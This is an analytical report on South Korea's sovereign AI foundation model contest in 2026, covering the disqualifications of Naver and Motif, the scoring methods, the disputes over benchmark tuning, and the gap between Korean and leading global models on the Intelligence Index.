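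Naver could fairly say that the extra training had adapted the encoder to Korean needs. But that training was also fine-tuning, because it started from another developer's weights. The call forbade fine-tuning another developer's model, and the main question was whether that ban also covered a single component.

Cho Kyunghyun, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the disqualification that followed was regrettable. He believed such a system's intelligence lies in how one capable network combines text, images and sound, while the encoders only supply the pieces. He strongly opposed making the criteria more detailed and stricter, and wanted judges to keep adjusting them as the technology changed. Wi Jong-hyun of Chung-Ang University considered it a problem to copy a model's core, but not to use helpful models for some parts. Others suspected that an American component would have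 caused less controversy. The Upstage affair gives that suspicion some support, because Solar Open's design also stayed close to an OpenAI model but the accusation concerned only the Chinese one.

The case for a strict definition is that the state plans to use the models in defence, diplomacy and national infrastructure. Dong-A Ilbo compared the rule to the one Korea follows for weapons, under which a single American screw can mean that Korea needs Washington's permission to export the whole system. The newspaper also pointed to the XZ Utils incident of 2024, in which someone planted a back door in widely used open-source software. That example would count against using any open-source software, but every team uses it and the ministry wasn't asking them to stop.

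The Asia Business Daily raised the more relevant worry that Alibaba might withdraw permission to use the encoder. Alibaba couldn't disable a file Naver had already downloaded, but a licence dispute could still make the encoder hard to use. If Naver had never trained a comparable encoder, it would also depend on Alibaba for the next version. Naver's offer to swap in its own encoder would address this worry, but in January Naver hadn't shown that it could make the swap.

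Other governments might have accepted the model. According to ZDNet Korea, European policymakers tend to treat an open-source model as sovereign if Europeans can control it on their own infrastructure and it complies with European law. India accepts foreign models that a company has retrained on Indian languages and data and developed into something people can use. Unlike the Korean rule, which depends on who made the model, both approaches depend on who controls it now.

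### SK Telecom and DeepSeek

The accusation against SK Telecom was weaker. It concerned settings in A.X K1, the company's 519-billion-parameter model, that resembled those of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open-weight model. SK Telecom replied that the model's structure was original and that nobody had reported one like it.

That claim was generous, since SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes adopting several widely used components that had worked well in other large models. One was DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. The engineers also adapted a scheme from Google's Gemma models, normalising the numbers before and after each block of experts, which made training steadier in a small trial run. They chose the size of 519 billion parameters themselves, calculating it from the computing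 power they expected to have.

But the engineers reported training the weights from scratch, on about 10 trillion tokens. They planned to train for roughly 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and later expanded to 1,536. SK Telecom supplied the chips itself, according to ZDNet Korea's *SKT 정예팀 AI 모델, 딥시크-V3.1 성능 앞섰다*. Similar settings give two networks a similar structure, but they are not evidence that one contains the other's trained weights.

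### The result of 15 January

The first evaluation gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user judgement. LG AI Research came first in all three, with 33.6, 31.6 and 25 points, for a total of 90.2 out of 100. SK Telecom said it had tied with LG for first place, at 9.2 out of 10, in one part of the benchmark score, a set of NIA tests covering mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety.

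LG, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and Upstage had the four highest scores. Under the original plan, only the fifth team, NC AI, would have been eliminated. The ministry also eliminated Naver because its model did not meet what officials called the originality requirement based on weights.

The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* reported that the industry had considered Naver likely to advance because of its long record of building its own models. Naver said it would not object to its elimination or apply again.

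### Was the rule clear, and did the ministry apply it evenly?

Naver had reason to know that using foreign weights was risky. The call required the team to do the pre-training itself, and Alibaba's encoder was valuable because Alibaba had already pre-trained it. The condition about licences also suggested a risk. To be safe, Naver could have asked the ministry or trained its own encoder.

The ministry also had reason to expect the problem. In August 2025 it had accepted Naver's plan for a single system that handled text, images and sound, and it had praised all five teams for starting from scratch. Borrowed encoders were common in such systems, yet the ministry published no rule on them, and serious discussion of the criteria began only after the teams had built their models. The rule was clear about whole models but not about their parts, which was a serious gap because the penalty was disqualification.

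The ministry was more consistent than its critics acknowledged. It judged models by whether teams had trained their own weights, which is also the test researchers usually use. Upstage and SK Telecom passed because they trained their own weights, though they borrowed designs, while Naver failed because it used foreign weights. The distinction is sensible because engineers who have learned a published design can use it again, but they can't necessarily reproduce another company's weights. However, the ministry's definition also requires a team to design its own architecture, and officials enforced that requirement loosely for everyone. They should have written down the rule they were applying.

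The rule also put only some teams at risk. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage entered text-only models, which need no image encoder. The government expected teams to start with language and add other abilities later, according to Dong-A Ilbo, while Naver had gone straight to images to stand out. Its rivals would face the same choice about encoders when they added images, but by then they would know how the rule applied.

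The ministry could have imposed a milder penalty, such as deducting points or giving Naver until the second evaluation to replace the encoder. By June 2026 Naver had built its own encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, and used it in a small model for defence, as it announced in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). This supports Naver's January statement that it could switch encoders, though a small model is an easier test than the one it had entered in the contest. It also suggests that a strong company could meet the ministry's demand.

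공 reports in *독파모 추가 공모서 '모티프 테크놀로지스' 선정…"기술 내재화 수준 높아"* that the ministry promised in February to divide the originality criterion into more detailed items for the second evaluation, drawing on the standards of global leaderboards. Companies had asked for roughly this in January, when they wanted to know which components they could take from open-source projects, but the promise came too late for Naver.

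### The extra round

The ministry announced on the day of the results that it would recruit another team. It offered that team GPUs, data and the official title of "K-AI company", and it let the eliminated teams apply again.

None of them wanted to. NC AI preferred to focus on AI for particular industries and for machines such as robots, and Kakao also declined. *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) cites someone in the industry who said that the announcement had come too abruptly for a company to catch up, and that many saw little to gain for the risk. An official at another startup said that a large consortium was a heavy burden for a small firm, and that Naver's removal had made the project look like a contest in which companies accused each other. Companies also feared being publicly eliminated a second time, and the damage to a company's reputation later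 became one of the main complaints about the format.

Choi Byoung-ho, a professor at Korea University, saw no commercial reason to return to the project. He thought companies should care more about building AI services they could export than about staying in it.

Two consortia applied, led by the startups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs. On 20 February the ministry chose Motif. It said Motif had proposed and built many core modules itself and had already developed its own models for text, images and video. Those were obvious things to look for after January. Trillion Labs accepted the result and said it would keep building models from scratch.

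Motif had a good claim to originality in both its design and its weights. It had altered the standard transformer with its own form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and its own activation function, a formula applied inside each layer. In November 2025 it had released a model of 12.7 billion parameters that ranked first among Korean models on a global index, according to ZDNet Korea's *추가 합류 모티프테크놀로지스 "기존 팀 뛰어넘는 성과 확신"*. Its consortium had 17 members, including three universities and Moreh, which makes software for running large groups of GPUs. For the contest, Motif promised a language model of 300 billion parameters, more than twenty times as large, and planned to add images and then robot control.

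The ministry gave Motif the same support as the others, including 1.75 billion won for its own data and a share of about 10 billion won in joint data purchases, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported.

The extra round still caused a dispute over fairness, which 조 and 민, looking back in September, counted among the project's main problems. Motif had skipped a round in which two other teams lost their places. But the three surviving teams had been building models for the project since August 2025, and Motif had only one round to catch up. The ministry eliminated Motif six months after it joined.

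## Why was the Korean leader on the global index eliminated?

Motif was eliminated on 18 August 2026 even though its model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of the four competitors. The index counted for only a quarter of the marks in the second evaluation, and Motif came last in every other part. It finished with 65.8 points out of 100. LG AI Research, which had the lowest index score, got 69.0 and advanced in third place.

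### How the marks were divided

As in January, benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert judgement 35 and user judgement 25. The ministry had changed what went into each part.

The Intelligence Index now supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The ministry commissioned the tests, and the results came out on 13 August. The version used combines nine tests. Agent tasks make up 34 percent of the score, coding and scientific reasoning 24 percent each, and general ability 18 percent, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 싸움은 체급 순이 아니었다… 독파모 성적표 뒤집힌 이유*. The index doesn't test Korean, and a new version that replaces its main tests can move a model's score by 10 to 20 points, according to SBS's *독파모 글로벌 평가 '이변'…모티프·업스테이지 1·2위*. The other 15 points came from NIA's own tests of mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions.

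Five of the expert panel's ten outside members came from universities, three from industry and two from research institutes. 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the panel could award up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for expected impact and contribution. The last category had been worth 10 points in January, but the ministry raised it after hearing that the first evaluation had given too little weight to practical use.

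Two groups of users tried the models. The heads of 49 AI startups controlled 15 points, and a new panel of 185 members of the public controlled 10. About 1,400 people applied for the public panel, and the ministry drew 200 at random, with quotas for age and sex. Some dropped out because they had conflicts of interest or never submitted their answers. The ministry also filtered out block votes, such as full marks for one company, Ryu said in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

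On the day of the result, the ministry published only the average scores and the gaps between first and fourth. The four teams averaged 22.5 points for benchmarks, 28.8 from the experts and 17.6 from users, with gaps of 4.0, 2.4 and 5.0 respectively. The ministry named the leaders two days later. It released all the scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures in 송's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어*.

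| Part (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

### Was any part decisive?

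At the briefing on 18 August, Ryu told reporters that the gaps in all three parts were so small that it was hard to call any one of them decisive. He also said that Motif had done somewhat worse than the others in usability and applicability, which Lee quoted him as saying "carried a substantial weight". 정's *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* (2026), a report in the Korean daily Electronic Times, took the second remark as the explanation and attributed the result to usability more than performance.

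The scores support that reading. Motif needed to beat LG to stay in. It was 4.0 points ahead of LG on benchmarks, 2.4 behind with the experts and 4.8 behind with users:

$$4.0 - 2.4 - 4.8 = -3.2$$

The user part was decisive. Without it, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so the ministry would have eliminated LG instead of Motif. Without the expert part, Motif would still have come last.

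Ryu was right on a narrower point when he told reporters that the new public panel hadn't changed the outcome. Without the public's 10 points, Motif would still have been 1.3 points behind LG. With the public's points counted but not the professionals' 15, it would have been 0.3 behind. Either group's marks were therefore enough to eliminate Motif without the other's.

The maximum points for a part are a poor guide to how much it affected the result. The experts had 35 points to give, more than anyone else, but they scored the three surviving teams within 0.4 points of each other. NIA's tests separated all four teams by only 0.7 points. These two parts made up half of the total points, so most of the difference between the survivors came from the index and the users' scores.

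### The complaint about benchmark tuning

Some people in the industry doubted Motif's index score before the result came out. AfterQuery, an American company that sells AI training data, had approached teams in the contest around the time of ICML, a machine-learning conference held in Korea in July. It suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, iNews24 reported. This led to complaints about "benchmaxxing", or optimising a model for known tests so that its scores overstate its general ability.

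The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm said it had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of a test instead of the skill it measures. Ryu said the ministry had relied on that answer and its experts' checks, and had not let the complaint affect the marks.

On 27 August, iNews24 reported that AfterQuery had called itself on LinkedIn the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. AfterQuery had also advertised Motif's results on four benchmarks. Two of them, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, are in the current index, and a third was in an earlier version. Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, replied that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent task. He said that a generally useful model has to handle such tasks, and that its scores rise because it has become better at them.

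Artificial Analysis's answer doesn't settle this. Someone in the industry told iNews24 that the firm receives only the model's outputs, so it can't see what data a team used in training. The complaint also went beyond memorised answers. A developer can write thousands of new banking tasks that resemble a known test without seeing the test's questions. Training on them does make a model better at banking tasks, as Lim said, but it may raise the model's index score by more than its ability at everything else.

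Rivals wanted Motif to publish its scores from before and after it used AfterQuery's data. Those scores would show how much the data had helped, but not whether the improvement carried over to other work. Running all four models on agent tasks outside the index would be a better check. NIA's tests are weak evidence of whether it carried over, because they mostly measure other skills and Motif trailed the leader by less than a point.

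The ministry gave Motif full credit for its index score, so the dispute can't explain the elimination. The ministry also praised Motif that day for agent and coding results close to those of the leading global companies, according to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"* (안, 2026).

### Motif's appeal

Motif took the result calmly at first. On 18 August it said the project had been meaningful because it proved that a company could develop a frontier-level model in Korea through technology alone, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. A week later Motif filed a formal objection, which it made public on 27 August.

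Motif asked for the detailed scores, the reasoning behind them and a new review, but said it would stay out of the third round whatever the ministry decided. According to Segye Ilbo, it also complained that a senior official had reportedly said Motif 3 reasoned less well in practice than its benchmarks suggested. Such a remark could hurt a startup that sells its technology. In *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, 유 (2026) also interpreted the appeal as a move to protect Motif's future business.

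**The conversion of index points.** Motif objected that its lead of 16 index points over LG had shrunk to about 4 in the evaluation. The scores fit a simple proportional rule:

$$\text{marks} = 25 \times \frac{\text{index score}}{100}$$

Motif's unrounded index score of 47.4 out of 100 converts to 11.85 marks out of 25, or 11.9 after rounding. A 16-point lead out of 100 is proportionally the same as a 4-mark lead out of 25, so the conversion did not reduce Motif's relative advantage.

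The objection makes more sense as a complaint that the parts used their scales differently. The best of the four models got less than half of the available index marks, while the experts gave even the lowest-placed team 77 percent of the marks they could award. One alternative would be to give the best team full marks and scale the others proportionally. The next table does this first for the index alone and then for all five parts.

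| Method | Motif | LG AI Research | Team eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's method | 65.8 | 69.0 | Motif |
| Best team gets full marks on the index only | 78.9 | 77.6 | LG AI Research |
| Best team gets full marks in every part | 89.7 | 90.3 | Motif |

The choice of scale could therefore have changed the result, but only if the part Motif was best at had received special treatment. Under the ministry's method, Motif would have overtaken LG only if the index had carried a weight of about 37 points out of 100, with the other parts reduced in proportion.

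Motif also had fair warning of how the scoring would be weighted. On 20 February, the day Motif joined, the ministry said the second evaluation would focus on how widely industry could use the models, according to ZDNet Korea's *독자성 잣대 세분화…8월 2차 평가 '진검승부'* (2026). The ministry later said it had settled the criteria with the teams beforehand and that none had objected (Segye Ilbo). The ministry's Kim Kyung-man defended the emphasis on use, saying that use was the purpose of the project.

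Motif couldn't understand why the experts gave their highest marks to LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, the model with the lowest index score. It pointed out that LG had more than doubled the size of its model since the first round with little gain on benchmarks. K-EXAONE 2.0 is more than twice the size of Motif 3, which has 314 billion parameters.

The two results are compatible, because 15 of the experts' 35 points were for impact and plans. The ministry praised LG for its strategy of working with international organisations and for managing its model's risks, Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. SK Telecom won credit for putting its model into large commercial services and testing agents in defence, manufacturing, law and tax. Upstage had tested its model on the web portal Daum and worked with FuriosaAI on Korean chips. A company with existing customers can collect this kind of evidence more easily than a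 research startup can.

Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, thought the emphasis was reasonable. In his column *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (2026), he argued that Motif's score proved its model's potential, but that there was still little public evidence of large-scale use. He wanted the state to ask whether a model stays stable when many people use it at once, works with a company's own databases and is affordable to run. These are good questions, but the published scores don't show how far the experts examined them. Someone at a rival company, who welcomed the release of the scores, told ZDNet Korea it was still unclear how the ministry had chosen the experts or what they had based their marks on.

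The users who scored the models knew which company had made each one. Motif, which had asked for blind testing, argued that this might have helped familiar brands. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry had rejected blind testing since the first round because users could identify a model by asking it questions.

Nobody has measured how much the names affected the scores. The heads of AI startups probably knew Motif better than the public did, so a lack of fame should have hurt it less with them. Yet Motif got 56 percent of the professionals' marks and 57 percent of the public's, while the other three averaged about 75 percent with each group. Upstage, another startup, got 7.3 from the public, close behind SK Telecom and LG. These results suggest that users liked Motif's model or the service around it less, although Upstage had been in the contest longer and may have been better known. Blind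 testing would have saved Motif only if it had closed two-thirds of the gap with LG in the user part.

The other teams had little sympathy for Motif. They told ZDNet Korea that Motif had asked for scores, got them, and then started questioning the experts. One team said naming the experts would make them unavailable for later evaluations. It added that Korea had so few suitable people that organisers had discussed using foreign professors.

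In October, the National Assembly took up a related problem, the repeated use of the same evaluators. 최 (2026) reported in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* that five of the eight experts who chose Motif in February had served on earlier panels for the project, and three had taken part in the first evaluation. Over five years, 57 percent of the 7,521 evaluators on NIPA's register judged nothing, while the busiest tenth of the others did 38 percent of the work. These figures suggest that NIPA could have looked further, although it evaluates many kinds of project and most people on the register may not be able to judge a language model. NIPA's president promised to review the repeated appointments.

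NIPA dismissed Motif's appeal on 10 September. The notice reportedly gave no reasons and did not rule on the points Motif had raised. The ministry said it would explain the decision to Motif separately, according to ZDNet Korea. Kim had said in August that the review would focus on whether the procedure had been unfair. Much of Motif's appeal was about how the scoring was designed, so a review of procedure was unlikely to help it. The ministry could have explained this publicly, since it was about to use a similar evaluation to choose the winners.

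### The rules for the third round

iNews24 reported that when Bae questioned the contest's rules on 27 August, he also said that industry and universities should be able to use the Korean models immediately, but that developers still found them lacking. The ministry told the three remaining teams that it would consult them on new criteria and that the 40-35-25 split could change.

At least one of those teams wanted benchmarks to count for less, arguing that a relatively small model could raise its score by focusing on particular tests. All three had just lost to Motif on the index, so they had an interest in discounting it. Another participant warned that reducing the benchmark share would give the experts and users more power, and that the expert marks were already unclear.

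Outside specialists made more detailed proposals to iNews24 in early September. Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, recommended using several benchmarks for different abilities, because reusing old tests encourages tuning to them. Choi Byoung-ho of Korea University wanted tests that reflected Korean language, culture, factories and security needs. Lee proposed using the index either as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the total score. He said a higher share would direct the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. The index had counted for 25 percent in August, so his second option would keep its weight about the same.

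Several proposals concerned usability. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University said the ministry should give teams concrete targets in advance, so that they could prepare and accept the result. Lee wanted repeatable measurements, such as response delay, running costs and results from trials in industry and public services. Park Seung-hee, a vice president at the company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that a user's opinion also depends on the interface and the tools connected to the model. She proposed recording which version and system each user tested. Such records would have helped in August, when nobody could tell whether users disliked Motif 3 itself or the way Motif presented it.

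The National Assembly's research service went further and suggested judging the project by how many people and companies use the models, by market share and by the contribution to Korea's AI industry. Ahn told ZDNet Korea that there was too little data on how much Korean models are used to do this objectively. Without that data, a usage score would be another subjective judgement. It would also favour SK Telecom, which can offer a model to its own customers.

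Kim Kyung-man promised a "moving target" for the third round and wanted it to follow agents, difficult reasoning and coding. These subjects already make up more than four-fifths of the Intelligence Index, where Motif was strongest, so following his plan would put more emphasis on the abilities of the team the ministry has just eliminated. If the ministry reduces the weight of benchmarks instead, it will need another way to find out whether the remaining teams are keeping up.

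In early November the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from users. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that the talks were moving toward hiding them. The ministry said only that it would announce the criteria once they were final, and as of 24 November it had still not confirmed the change. By then the three teams had used more than half of their development time.

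## How far behind the best models are the Korean ones?

In August 2026 the best Korean model, Motif 3, reached about 75 percent of the world leader's score on the Intelligence Index, against a target of 95 percent. Days later the ministry eliminated the team that built it. The best model from a surviving team, Upstage's Solar Open 2, reached 59 percent. American and Chinese developers have released stronger models since then. The state lends too few chips to close the gap without large gains in efficiency.

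### The four models

The table lists the four second-round models and their 13 August scores, as reported by Edaily. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The last column compares each score with the leader's 63.

| Model | Team | Parameters | Context length in tokens | Index score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 262,000 (test version) | 47 | 75% |
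| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 1 million | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 128,000, extendable to 256,000 | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 262,000 | 31 | 49% |

The two startups did better than the two conglomerates, using models less than half the size of theirs. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called Motif 3 the best open model from outside China. It was comfortably ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and of Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines. Motif had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million, while Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion in its first funding round alone.

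Solar Open 2 has the longest context of the four. In most language models, each layer keeps a record of the earlier text that grows with every token, so long documents take a lot of time and computing power to process. Three-quarters of the layers in Solar Open 2 use linear attention instead, which keeps a fixed-size summary. According to the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team also trained twelve specialist versions for agent work and then combined their skills in one model. Solar Open 2 beat open-weight models of similar size on a coding test, a general knowledge test and a set of agent tasks.

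SK Telecom's model did best in mathematics. OhmyNews reported that it reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and tied for the highest score, 97.1 percent, on questions from AIME, an American school competition. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to reduce the computation needed for long texts. For each token it processes, the model uses only 2,048 earlier positions, or 1.6 percent of a full 128,000-token context.

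LG made K-EXAONE 2.0 by adding layers to its first-round model, widening them and training the result further. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* compares the model with three Chinese open-weight models and reports that it did best at finding information in long texts and on safety. It did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where it scored 18.3 and the Chinese models scored between 28.7 and 37.7. The ministry praised it for ranking ninth in the world on a measure of how rarely a model invents an answer when it doesn't know the right one.

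LG and Upstage both reused weights from their own first-round models, unlike Naver, which used Alibaba's encoder. The reused weights made up only 2.3 percent of the parameters in Upstage's new model.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

Artificial Analysis itself runs the nine tests in the August version of the index. GDPval-AA consists of professional tasks such as preparing documents. τ³-Banking tests whether a model can use a bank's software to help customers, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks using a computer's command line. SciCode tests scientific programming. GPQA Diamond, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam contain difficult questions, mostly about science. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses about facts, and AA-LCR requires reasoning across long documents.

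Nearly all of this is in English. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) cautions that the index doesn't fully assess how models handle other languages or images, and that a difference in scores doesn't show what caused it. Better data, further training and more time to reason can each raise a score. The index therefore measures how well a model does difficult English-language office, programming and science tasks. Doing well on these is close to what people mean by a frontier model, but the index leaves out much of what a Korean company would want to know before adopting one.

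### How far the models were from the target

At the first evaluation the best Korean model was 19 index points behind the world's best, and at the second it was 16 behind, OhmyNews reported. The Korean score at the second was 47, so the leader had 47 + 16 = 63. The ministry's target works out as follows:

$$\frac{47}{63} \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad 0.95 \times 63 \approx 60$$

Motif 3 therefore needed another 13 points. Lee reported that at the 18 August briefing, Ryu cited the narrower gap as evidence that Korea had strengthened its position among the world's three leading AI powers. But the gap had narrowed only because of Motif. Solar Open 2 was 26 points behind the leader, more than the 19-point gap in January.

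Comparing the scores as percentages gives a similar result. GPT-5.2 led the index in January with 51 points. A gap of 19 would put the best Korean model at 32, or 63 percent of the leader's score. Seven months later, the best Korean model was at 75 percent if Motif is included and 59 percent if it is not. Artificial Analysis revised its tests in between, which could explain the drop from 63 to 59 percent.

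Upstage had a better model than Solar Open 2, the one it entered. Its Solar Pro 4 scored 42 in late August, Edaily reported, compared with a leading score of 63 two weeks earlier. This suggests that Upstage could do better in the third round than Solar Open 2's score implies, though Solar Pro 4 was still far behind the best models.

### Why 75 percent is hard to interpret

A person who weighs 75 percent as much as another weighs three-quarters as much on any scale, because all scales agree on what zero means. Index scores don't have this property. Raschka describes how the current index converts results on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Artificial Analysis rates the models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess that turns the results of many pairwise comparisons into ratings. It then converts each rating into a score between 0 and 1:

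$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

For example, two models with ratings of 1,500 and 1,100 would score 0.5 and 0.3, so the weaker model would have 60 percent of the stronger one's score. If Artificial Analysis had started the scale at 0 instead of 500 and kept the top at 2,500, the same two models would score 0.6 and 0.44, and the weaker one would have 73 percent. On either scale, the Elo formula gives the weaker model about one win in eleven comparisons with the stronger one, which a reader couldn't guess from either percentage.

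Most of the other tests count correct answers, so they have a natural zero, but the ratio of two models' scores still depends on how hard the questions are. Knowing that a model is "75 percent as good" as another doesn't help someone predict whether it can do a particular job reliably.

Differences in points are a somewhat better guide, because they can be compared with past differences. Kan and colleagues have often criticised benchmarks but still think they point in the right direction. They wrote that a gap of ten or more points on the index has almost always gone with a step change in ability, such as the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. By that standard, Motif 3 was more than one step behind the leader, and the three surviving models were between two and a half and a little over three steps behind.

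An average can also hide where a model is weak. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4, a French model, scored 26 overall on the current version of the index, but 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science. Two models with the same overall score could be useful to different people.

### What "third in the world" means

The ministry ranks Korea third in the world after the United States and China. Artificial Analysis agreed on 26 August, calling it "a clear third place". The ranking compares countries by their best models, so Korea can be third even if many models are ahead of its own. Motif 3 came tenth in a ranking that counted only each company's best model. Among open-weight models it was about sixth, according to OhmyNews.

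South Korea would have ranked third even without Motif, because K-EXAONE 2.0, with 31 points, was also ahead of the leading European and Canadian models. But it was well behind China, in second place. On 17 August the programmer Willison (2026) noted that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 53 points each. He was more impressed by Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model that scored 52. Motif 3 scored five points less than Qwen, though it has more than eleven times as many parameters.

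The ministry also pointed out that all four Korean models were on a list of notable AI models kept by Epoch AI, an American research group. By August, only American, Chinese and Korean models had made the list in 2026. This suggests that researchers abroad take the Korean models seriously. However, the list isn't a ranking, and a model can be notable without being close to the best.

### Performance in Korean

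An index made up of English tests could underrate models designed for Korean users, and the teams' own results give this some support. SK Telecom reported that A.X K2 scored higher than leading open-weight models on KMMLU-Pro, which uses questions from Korean professional licensing exams, and on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture. Upstage reported that Solar Open 2 had the highest average on Korean tests among the models it compared, including foreign companies' faster, cheaper models. On Upstage's own test of Korean office work, Solar Open 2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than six times as large.

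LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, by contrast, scored 69.1 on KMMLU-Pro, behind all three Chinese models in its comparison, which scored between 75.8 and 80.5. It also came last on CLIcK, so a model built in Korea evidently won't always beat Chinese ones on tests of knowledge about Korea.

None of these comparisons included the strongest closed models. Researchers at Seoul National University did test two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 9,396 questions in Korean. 서 (2026) reported in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that foreign models came first in all seven areas. In basic science, the best foreign model was less than four percentage points ahead of the best Korean one. The gap was almost 24 points in common sense and understanding of context, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.4 percent and LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 69.8.

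The study is weak evidence about the contest's models because the researchers tested an older generation of Korean models. EXAONE 4.0 has only 32 billion parameters, so the comparison with Claude was lopsided. But Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which is about the same size, beat every Korean model at following instructions. The best foreign models also scored almost perfectly in some areas, so a Korean model could not have beaten them by much. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, answered 98.8 percent of the questions about literary texts correctly.

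Korean models do have a cost advantage. According to Upstage, foreign models split the same Korean text into 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar Open 2 does. Users who pay by the token or need to fit a long document into a limited context benefit from this even when the model is no more capable.

### The gap since August

Motif 3's 47 points can't be compared directly with a December score because Artificial Analysis overhauled the index in early September and made a larger revision on 27 October. Its co-founder George Cameron denied that the September overhaul was related to Motif's elimination (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). Only four of the nine tests from August remain, all in new versions.

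Artificial Analysis (2026) weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25 percent each in its new index. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test material. This should interest the ministry after the argument about Motif's scores.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Among developers that publish their models' weights, China's Moonshot AI scored highest, with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it hadn't yet released that model's weights.

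These scores make the Korean target look very demanding. The top score was 58, so a model needed 55.1 to reach 95 percent of it, and on that day only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that did. Google's model fell short at 86 percent of the top score, and Moonshot's reached 79 percent. The ministry had set this target for companies with about a thousand borrowed chips.

The revision also widened the gap between closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12, presumably because the older tests had made open-weight models look closer to the best than they were on harder work. The 16-point Korean gap came from even older tests, so it might also be larger on the newer ones.

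The leaders changed again in November. By mid-month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon around the same time. At the end of November Artificial Analysis compared 15 leading models, none of them Korean, in six professional fields. The best Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4 Max, ranked around tenth. Kimi was 9 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in strategy and operations and 22 behind in engineering.

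### K-EXAONE 2.5

Of the three remaining teams' newer models, only LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.5 offers much of a clue to the third round. LG made it by training version 2.0 for about eight more weeks, and opened free access to it on 9 November. LG describes it as a model for checking techniques that the company will use in its third-round entry. The company wants to finish that entry, with "frontier-level performance", by January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026).

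LG compared it with two Chinese models on agent tasks. The figures below come from 황 (2026), *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, except GLM-5.3's SWE-Bench Pro score, which 이 reported for Newspim.

| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office software) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software development) | 59.2 | 58.4 | 64.0 |

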